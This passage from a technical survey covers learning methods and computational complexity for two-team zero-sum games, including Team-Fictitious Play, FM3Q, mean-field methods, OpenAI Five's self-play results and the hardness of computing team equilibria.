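A weaker pull would not stop the growth, and a stronger one would keep the players so close to θ that they and θ would drift away together. In the four-player game, ρ = 2ω and σ = 2, so with ω = 0.5 any k between −5 and −1 works. In the matching game, the range is from −4 to −0.5. If a pattern grows without rotating, the two limits coincide and no k works. The method therefore cannot keep two teammates choosing independently with 50/50 odds against a fixed opponent, because they leave that saddle point in a straight line. A more general version replaces k and p with matrices and covers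 more equilibria, but choosing the matrices may require knowing the equilibrium in advance.

Even if learning converges to a Nash equilibrium, teammates may still gain by changing their strategies together. In the four-player game, either team could gain ω/2 by agreeing on one side of the coin, so the equilibrium has an exploitability of ω.

*Diffusion Stochastic Learning Over Adaptive Competing Networks* (2025) proves convergence for two teams of learners who exchange strategies with their neighbours. The members of each team end up close to a common strategy, and the paper's assumptions guarantee a unique Nash equilibrium. The four-player game also has a unique equilibrium, so uniqueness alone does not guarantee convergence.

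### Team-Fictitious Play

Donmez and colleagues solve the coordination problem and the moving-opponent problem at different speeds. In their Team-Fictitious Play (Team-FP), the same one-round game repeats, and every round has three steps:

1. Each team selects one member at random. All the others repeat their last action, which is the method's inertia.
2. The selected player calculates what each of its actions would earn, given its teammates' last actions and its belief about the opposing team. It then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(expected payoff / τ), where the temperature τ controls how often it experiments.
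3. Everyone observes the joint actions. If the opposing team played b, the belief π about that team changes to π + α(b − π), where α is 1/(k + 1) in round k. The belief is thus the average of past play.

The belief covers the opposing team's joint actions, so it records whether the opponents tend to act together. As evidence builds up, each new round changes the belief less, and by round 1,000 it shifts by only about 0.1% per round. The team therefore faces an almost stationary opponent for long stretches.

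During such a stretch, the teammates need to find their best joint action. They respond to one another's latest actions, because an average would hide whether they matched. If the belief stayed exactly fixed, the team would in the long run play joint action a with probability proportional to

exp(V(a, π)/τ).

The team therefore plays the best joint action most often, even if it has to pass through a worse one to reach it. In the game from Liu and colleagues, the team earns 1 if both teammates pick 0 and 2 if both pick 1. Policy gradients can get stuck on the pair that earns 1. With τ = 0.5, Team-FP would take about 30 rounds on average to leave that pair, and would then play the best pair about 87% of the time. With τ = 0.1, it would play the best pair more than 99.99% of the time, but would need about 88,000 rounds to reach it.

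The proof divides time into blocks and compares real play with a hypothetical version in which beliefs stay fixed within each block. Later in training, beliefs change so little that the two versions are nearly the same. Each team then behaves like a single player using smoothed fictitious play, apart from a bounded error, which the proof shows does not prevent convergence.

The theorem covers zero-sum potential team games. These may have more than two teams, as long as the teams interact in pairs. Teammates may have different payoffs if they share a potential function, and the teams' potentials must sum to zero. Two-team zero-sum games are a special case. With probability 1, the sum of what all teams could gain by deviating jointly eventually stays at or below a level that approaches

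τ ln |A|,

where |A| is the number of joint actions of all the players together. The matching game has eight, so τ = 0.1 gives a bound of about 0.21. For two teams of eleven players with ten actions each, the same temperature gives about 5.1, because every player adds to the logarithm. In an independent variant, each player updates with probability δ without waiting for a selection. This adds an error that shrinks to zero with δ.

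The same bound holds against stationary opponents, except that |A| counts only the team's own joint actions. Team-FP therefore approaches a team best response, whereas most policy gradient methods guarantee only a Nash equilibrium among teammates. This result applies to one-round games with known payoffs, and Donmez and colleagues do not prove anything about how long convergence takes.

The average of the team's joint actions converges, and this average is a correlated policy. In the matching game, it approaches the TMECor, an even mix of "both pick 0" and "both pick 1", apart from occasional mismatches. The actual choices are far more predictable. With τ = 0.1 and an opponent whose choices look like fair coin tosses, the teammates switch numbers only about once in 300 rounds, so an opponent who copied their last choice would leave them with almost no payoff. To play the average safely against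 such an opponent, the team would need a secret shared signal in every round.

In simulations with two teams of four, Team-FP came close to a team Nash equilibrium, while multiplicative weights and smoothed fictitious play did not. Convergence was faster when pairs of teammates acted as one player, and fastest when whole teams did. With three teams of three, a team learned much faster against stationary opponents than against opponents who were also using Team-FP. Team-FP also worked in a security game where one chief guards six airport gates against three intruders who decide separately. An extension to Markov games has no proof, but it reached a gap near zero in a test with two states and ten steps.

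### One value function for both teams

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FM3Q*, extend QMIX to both teams. The mixer takes in the opponents' Q-functions too, and raising one of these can never increase the first team's joint value, Q_tot. When every player picks the action with its own highest Q, these choices together give the minimax result under Q_tot. Learning moves Q_tot(s, a, b) towards

r + γ min over b′ of max over a′ of Q_tot(s′, a′, b′).

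Each application of this update shrinks the distance between any two candidate value functions by a factor of γ, so the estimates converge. The proof assumes data on every joint action and requires deterministic policies to satisfy what Hu and colleagues call the individual-global-minimax condition. Under this condition, the joint actions must be the same whichever team commits first, and each player's own best action must match its part in those joint actions.

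The matching game fails this condition because, with deterministic plans, the team gets 0 if it commits first and 1 if it commits second. The mixer is even more restrictive. It can fit a game exactly only if every player has an action in every situation that is at least as good as its other actions, whatever the other players do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic policies may be unable to reach an equilibrium that requires randomising.

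FM3Q learned quickly in three less demanding games: two-a-side Pong, a three-a-side race to a target and two-a-side robot shooting. The comparison used eight runs per method, and the competing methods (self-play, PSRO and a related method) all trained their teams with QMIX. Against scripted opponents, FM3Q scored about 0.95, 30 and 0.7 in the three games, while the best competing scores were 0.8, 20 and 0.55. Opponents trained to exploit FM3Q gained little. A larger store of past games made training steadier, probably because it kept examples of strategies the teams had already learned to beat.

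### Teams of hundreds or thousands

Very large teams of interchangeable players allow a different simplification. In a zero-sum mean-field team game, rewards and transitions depend only on what fraction of each team is in each state, and on a player's own state and action. If 1,000 players can each be in one of three states, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of players but only 501,501 ways to divide the total number among the states. Garrido-Merchán describes the one-team version as a Markov decision process whose states are distributions, with one planner for the whole population. Fixing the opposing team's policy would give the first team a problem of this kind.

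MF-MAPPO, from Jeloka and colleagues, trains two such teams at once. Each team has one policy, which takes a player's state and both teams' distributions as inputs. Its critic receives only the distributions, so it does not grow with the number of players.

Sharing a policy lowers a team's guaranteed value only slightly here, because random splits are predictable in large teams. If each of 1,000 players goes left with probability 1/2, close to 500 will go left. Jeloka and colleagues prove that the best shared policy has a worst-case value within a constant times 1/√N of the best value that any independent policy could guarantee, where N is the size of the smaller team. Quadrupling the size of both teams halves this bound on the gap, and the bound holds even if the opponents all use different policies. The result requires rewards to change smoothly with fractions such as the share of players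 who go left, so it doesn't cover games where one player's mistake can ruin the outcome for the whole team.

This theorem describes the policy that maximises φ but doesn't establish whether simultaneous training finds it. The best evidence on whether it does comes from a version of rock-paper-scissors with 1,000 players per side, who can only keep their current shape or move to the next one. MF-MAPPO's average reward was −0.331, compared with an exact value of −1/3, and its teams reached the equilibrium distribution. Three simpler adaptations of PPO also found the equilibrium. The earlier mean-field method DDPG-MFTG did not, and it took almost 61 hours to train, compared with just over two for MF-MAPPO.

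In a battlefield game with 100 players per side, attackers try to reach a target and defenders disable them by outnumbering them in a cell. Against MF-MAPPO's defenders, MF-MAPPO's attackers scored 76 and the next-best attackers scored 62. MF-MAPPO's defenders also conceded the least to every type of attacker that scored. Nobody trained new opponents against the finished teams, so these results do not measure exploitability. When players had to estimate the opposing team's distribution by communicating with teammates, moderate noise changed the total reward by less than 5%.

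Related theory covers games with more than two teams. *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games* (2025) models any number of large teams, each with a central player who chooses a common policy, and includes random shocks that affect a whole team at once. *Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) cites MF-MAPPO and studies risk-averse games among several large populations. *DelAC* (2026) proves that team-symmetric games of any size have a Nash equilibrium in which teammates use the same policy, and introduces an actor-critic method for them. Such an equilibrium can be poor for small teams, as in the game where two teammates have to pick different numbers.

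### What self-play has achieved without a guarantee

The best-known success is OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, a video game with five heroes per side. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained it with PPO for ten months, as described in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copies of one network controlled the five heroes, and each copy received an input identifying its hero. Teammates in Dota 2 share their vision of the map, so private information was hardly an obstacle.

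The current team played itself in 80% of training games and past versions in the other 20%. Playing past versions was meant to prevent "strategy collapse", in which a team loses the ability to handle strategies that its latest opponent no longer uses. Past versions that the team beat gradually became less likely to be picked as opponents.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 heroes. Before the public games that followed, OpenAI said it did not know how exploitable the system was, and that its earlier one-against-one bot had been exploitable. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the 7,257 public games, although the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

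A second training run gives a much stronger test. Berner and colleagues trained a new team, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment, using about a fifth of the computing power. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which had beaten the world champions. OpenAI Five's worst-case win rate was therefore below 2%, even though Rerun was not trained specifically to exploit it. In equilibrium, two equally placed teams would each win half their games.

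Self-play can still teach teams a lot about cooperation. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains three-a-side drone teams with one policy for tactics and others for flying skills. When the tactical and flying policies learned together in self-play, the drones began to switch between passing and attacking, which they had not done in earlier training stages. *VolleyBots*, which supplied the task, leaves Team-PSRO and fictitious cross-play for future work.

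Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any two-team zero-sum environment that can run in parallel on enough machines. That may be true if solving a game means beating the best humans, but it is false if it means reaching equilibrium. In the game where everyone should pick 0, large teams in self-play almost always miss the only team Nash equilibrium, and running more copies of the game would not change what the teams learn.

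## How hard is it to compute a team equilibrium?

More computing power does not help a learning method that converges to the wrong equilibrium, but a better method might exist. Complexity theory studies the limits that apply to every possible method. It calls a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

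In team games, the difficulty of computing a solution depends on whether we want a team best response to one fixed opposing policy, a TME, a TMECor, or any Nash equilibrium, however bad for the team.

### Private information and map colouring

Finding a team best response is NP-hard when teammates have private information. This means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that we can check quickly. One problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is deciding whether we can colour a map with three colours so that neighbouring regions differ.

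Suppose a quizmaster privately names a region on a map to each of two teammates, choosing at random either the same region for both or two neighbouring regions. Each teammate answers with one of three colours. They win if they gave the same region the same colour, or neighbours different colours. The team can win every time exactly when the map has a valid three-colouring, so a fast method for finding team best responses would also solve map colouring. With 100 regions and 250 borders, the game has 5,400 possible endings but about 10⁹⁵ deterministic joint plans.

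The quizmaster follows a fixed rule, so this difficulty arises even without a strategic opponent. Finding a TME or TMECor in a game with private information is at least as hard, because it includes the special case where the opponent has only one policy. Celli and Gatti classify both problems as FNP-hard, the equivalent of NP-hard for problems that ask for a solution instead of a yes-or-no answer. They also show that the best-response problem is APX-hard, so even getting within some fixed percentage of the best payoff is NP-hard.

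If teammates can communicate throughout the game, the difficulty disappears, and Celli and Gatti prove that the team can compute its equilibrium in polynomial time. For example, if the teammates could tell each other their regions, they would win every time by giving the same answer for the same region and different answers for different regions.

In a one-round game without private information, a team best response is also easy to compute. We calculate the expected payoff of every joint action and pick the highest. A linear program finds a TMECor in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

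### Why a TME is hard to find even in one round

Finding a TME is still NP-hard in one-round games, as Borgs and colleagues proved in 2010. A second map game shows why. Each of two teammates picks a region and a colour, and the opponent tries to guess the region one of them picked. The team loses 1 if the opponent guesses right, if the teammates give the same region different colours, or if they give neighbouring regions the same colour. Otherwise, it loses nothing.

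Suppose the map has n regions and a valid colouring. If each teammate picks a region uniformly at random and gives it the colour it has in that colouring, they never clash, and the opponent guesses correctly with probability 1/n. No policy does better, because each teammate must pick some region with probability at least 1/n. To do as well, the teammates must pick all regions equally often and never clash. They pick separately, so every pair of regions sometimes comes up, and they can avoid clashes only if their colours form a valid colouring. The value of the TME is therefore enough to determine whether a valid colouring exists.

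With a shared signal, the teammates could pick the same random region and always colour it red, so they would never clash, whatever the map. The hard part of finding a TME is coordinating random choices that the teammates make separately.

Approximating the team's expected loss to within a small enough multiple of 1/n², where n is the number of regions on the map, is also NP-hard. This is because the loss is 1/n if a valid colouring exists and at least 1/n + 1/(72n²) if none does. But this difference may not matter in practice. With 100 regions, a colouring with a single bad border limits the expected loss to 0.0102, compared with 0.01 for a perfect colouring.

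### Problems that always have a solution

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so asking whether one exists is pointless. The hard part is finding it. Researchers classify such search problems by the reason that a solution must exist. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, describe three of these classes:

- **PPAD** covers problems like finding the end of a path. In a network of one-way links, each point has at most one link in and one link out. If we know where one path starts, it must end somewhere, but it may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is one of the hardest problems in PPAD.
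- **PLS** covers local search. If every move improves a score and there are finitely many positions, the search must eventually stop. It may take exponentially many moves.
- **CLS**, short for continuous local search, covers problems like finding a point where gradient descent stops, to very high precision. It contains exactly the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete or CLS-complete problem. Since CLS lies inside PPAD, a PPAD-complete problem is at least as hard as a CLS-complete one.

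Let ε be the most any player may gain by deviating. At inverse-polynomial precision, ε shrinks like 1/n or 1/n², where n is the input size. At exponentially fine precision, ε can shrink like 1/2ⁿ, so the number of correct digits grows with the input.

| Task | Type of game | Difficulty | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team best response | One round, no private information | Polynomial | Exact |
| Team best response | Private information | NP-hard | Hard even within some fixed percentage |
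| TME | One round, two or more teammates against one opponent | NP-hard | Inverse-polynomial |
| TMECor | One round | Polynomial in the payoff table | Exact |
| TMECor | Several moves, private information | NP-hard | Exact |
| Any Nash equilibrium | One against one | Polynomial | Exact |
| Any Nash equilibrium | Team against one opponent | CLS-complete | Exponentially fine |
| Any Nash equilibrium | Two against two, or larger teams | PPAD-complete | Inverse-polynomial |

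The Nash results are for one-round games. In 2023, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium between a team and one opponent is in CLS. The problem was already known to be in PPAD, like finding a Nash equilibrium in general, and they showed that it is also in PLS by using the Moreau envelope as the score that keeps improving. CLS-hardness followed from a 2021 result by Babichenko and Rubinstein about games in which all players share one reward. A 2025 paper extended the hardness result to just two teammates against one opponent.

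This argument fails when the opponents must also randomise independently, because a team policy that maximises φ may then not be part of any Nash equilibrium. In June 2026, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium between two full teams is as hard as in general games, even though the two sides' interests are exactly opposed.

### How the 2026 proof works

The proof turns a circuit puzzle into a team game, so that any method for finding a Nash equilibrium of the game also solves the puzzle. In the puzzle, every node of the circuit must be 0, 1 or undetermined. A NOR gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. A PURIFY gate has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or a 1 to both outputs, and if the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

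The circuit may contain loops. For example, suppose a PURIFY gate copies node u to nodes v and w, and a NOR gate combines v and w to produce u. If u is 0, then v and w are 0 and the NOR gate outputs 1, but if u is 1, it outputs 0. One solution is to leave u and w undetermined and set v to 0. Every such circuit has a solution, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

In the game, each node of the circuit corresponds to two blocks of probabilities, one controlled by each team. The node counts as 0 if the blocks are close together and 1 if they are far apart. The payoffs make the players' best responses follow the gates' rules. The payoffs also encode a second PPAD-hard problem, finding a resting point of a linear force inside a box. Every sufficiently precise equilibrium gives a solution to either the circuit or this second problem.

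Influence in a game runs in both directions, so a gate that reads a node also disturbs it. The construction therefore keeps many copies of each block, each with a different correction, so that in some copies the correction nearly cancels the disturbance. This idea comes from *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026), which proved that min-max optimisation is PPAD-hard for more general functions.

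The resulting payoff includes products of three probabilities controlled by three different teammates, so it does not yet fit teams of two. An identity turns these products into cubes:

6xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y)³ − (x + z)³ − (y + z)³ + x³ + y³ + z³.

An additional decision-maker then replaces each cube. The curve t³ lies on or above all its tangents for t between 0 and 1, so the highest tangent at any point is the one that touches the curve there. At t = 0.5, for example, the tangent drawn at 0.5 gives 0.125, while those drawn at 0.4 and 0.6 give 0.112 and 0.108. This decision-maker does best by choosing the highest tangent available. The payoff now multiplies only two quantities at a time, the probability of a tangent and its height, and its slopes, on which equilibrium depends, are nearly the same as before.

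The last step merges the many small decision-makers into two players per team. Each player chooses a small decision-maker and an action for it. An added hide-and-seek game makes the players choose each decision-maker with nearly equal probability. Further payoffs keep the two teammates' probabilities consistent.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) independently proved the same hardness result for two players against two in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. Both papers show that the problem is hard even in polymatrix games, where each player's payoff is simply a sum of separate interactions with each of the others.

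### Why gradient steps can still take polynomial time

IPGMax finds an approximate Nash equilibrium for a team against one opponent in polynomial time, although the same problem is CLS-complete. These results are compatible because IPGMax's running time is polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the approximation error, while CLS-completeness concerns algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of precision. The bound on IPGMax's rounds grows like 1/ε⁴, so each additional decimal digit multiplies it by 10,000.

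With two independent players on each side, no algorithm can compute an ε-approximate equilibrium even in time polynomial in 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time solution (P = PPAD). IPGMax does not contradict this result because it requires a single opponent.

It does not contradict the NP-hardness of the TME either, because it accepts any Nash equilibrium. In the second map game, it could stop at an equilibrium that doesn't show whether the map has a valid colouring.

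### What the results mean for learning

The hardness results apply to any learning rule that we can simulate on a computer, because such a rule is an algorithm. Unless P = PPAD, no rule with polynomial-time updates can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in every two-against-two game within a number of steps polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε. This limit holds whatever optimiser or learning-rate schedule the rule uses.

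Anagnostides and colleagues see their theorem as explaining why gradient methods fail to converge in a game with two players on each side. The theorem explains why no fast fix is likely to work for every game, but it doesn't explain the failure in this one. The equilibrium here is easy to calculate, since each of the four players just flips a fair coin, yet the methods miss it however long they run.

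*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that, for general smooth functions, any method that uses only values and gradients needs exponentially many of them to find an approximate stationary point. The proof does not depend on any assumption about P and PPAD. This limit does not apply to small teams with a payoff table. If each of four players has 100 actions, a learner can discover the whole game by trying all 100 million joint actions, so the difficulty is in computing the equilibrium.

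A shared signal avoids the problem in one-round games, because a linear program can then find a TMECor. The PPAD result therefore does not rule out fast versions of methods that output a correlated policy, such as Team-Fictitious Play.

### When a fixed error is acceptable

In practice, we might be satisfied if no player could gain more than 1% of the payoff range by changing strategy, however large the game. The June 2026 theorem does not cover a fixed error like this, and Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time method exists for it.

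For a fixed number of players, sampling lets us find an approximate equilibrium in less than exponential time. We can replace a player's equilibrium policy with a random sample of actions from it. If the sample size is proportional to log(m)/ε², where m is the number of actions and ε is the allowed error, payoffs change very little. Searching all samples of that size takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly m to the power log(m)/ε². The same approach finds a near-optimal independent policy for a team against one opponent, but it is too slow to use in practice. With two teammates, 100 actions per player and an error of 0.1, the standard bound requires about 920 draws per teammate, which gives more than 10¹³⁹ possible samples for each.

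More is known about general games, where players can have any payoffs. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that if finding the end of a path takes nearly exponential time, then finding an approximate Nash equilibrium takes at least quasi-polynomial time for some fixed error, even with two players. Deng, Li and colleagues extend this in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) to every fixed error below the full payoff range, provided the game has enough players. The games they prove hard are not contests between two teams, so the question remains open for team games.

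They also list the best error that polynomial-time methods can guarantee in general games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is about 0.31 for two players and 0.5 for three. A standard conversion extends the three-player result to four players with an error of about 0.67, which also applies to two-against-two games. That guarantee is very weak, and the theorem from June 2026 leaves a wide range of smaller errors unresolved.

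The "PCP for PPAD" conjecture may help to close the gap for games with many players, and OpenAI has announced a proof of it. The conjecture is that solving certain circuits is PPAD-hard even if each gate may be slightly wrong and a small fraction of gates may fail completely. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) assumes the conjecture and derives hardness at a fixed error in a market model. To apply it to team games, someone would still have to build such circuits out of two opposing teams without losing the tolerance for error.

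### Hard problems and easy games

Worst-case hardness means that no fast method works for every game, but any particular game may still be easy. The 2026 proof relies on extreme games. At the stage with cubic terms, the construction uses n¹⁶ copies of each block and requires ε below n⁻³⁹, where n is the size of the embedded force problem. For n = 10, that means ten quadrillion copies and an ε below 10⁻³⁹. Playing football or StarCraft well does not obviously require such precision.

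Real games may also have structure that makes them easier to solve. In the game from Maddila and colleagues, the poachers do not affect one another's success, so independent opponents can do everything that correlated ones can. Carminati and colleagues quickly solved poker games with over a million nodes when teammates had little private information. Both results are consistent with the hardness theorems, which show only that some games are hard.

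A method's speed in theory can be an equally poor guide to practice. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which says that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm behind the main theorem still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The result also doesn't directly contradict the assumption behind Rubinstein's bound because, as Deng, Li and colleagues explain, that assumption already allows for savings of the size OpenAI reports.

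For a particular game, we can often test the result of training directly. If all players see the full state and we know the rules, checking for a Nash equilibrium takes one ordinary best-response calculation per player. If the team faces a single opponent, calculating that opponent's best response also gives the team's worst-case value φ. This does not show whether another independent policy would guarantee more, and determining that is the NP-hard part of finding a TME.
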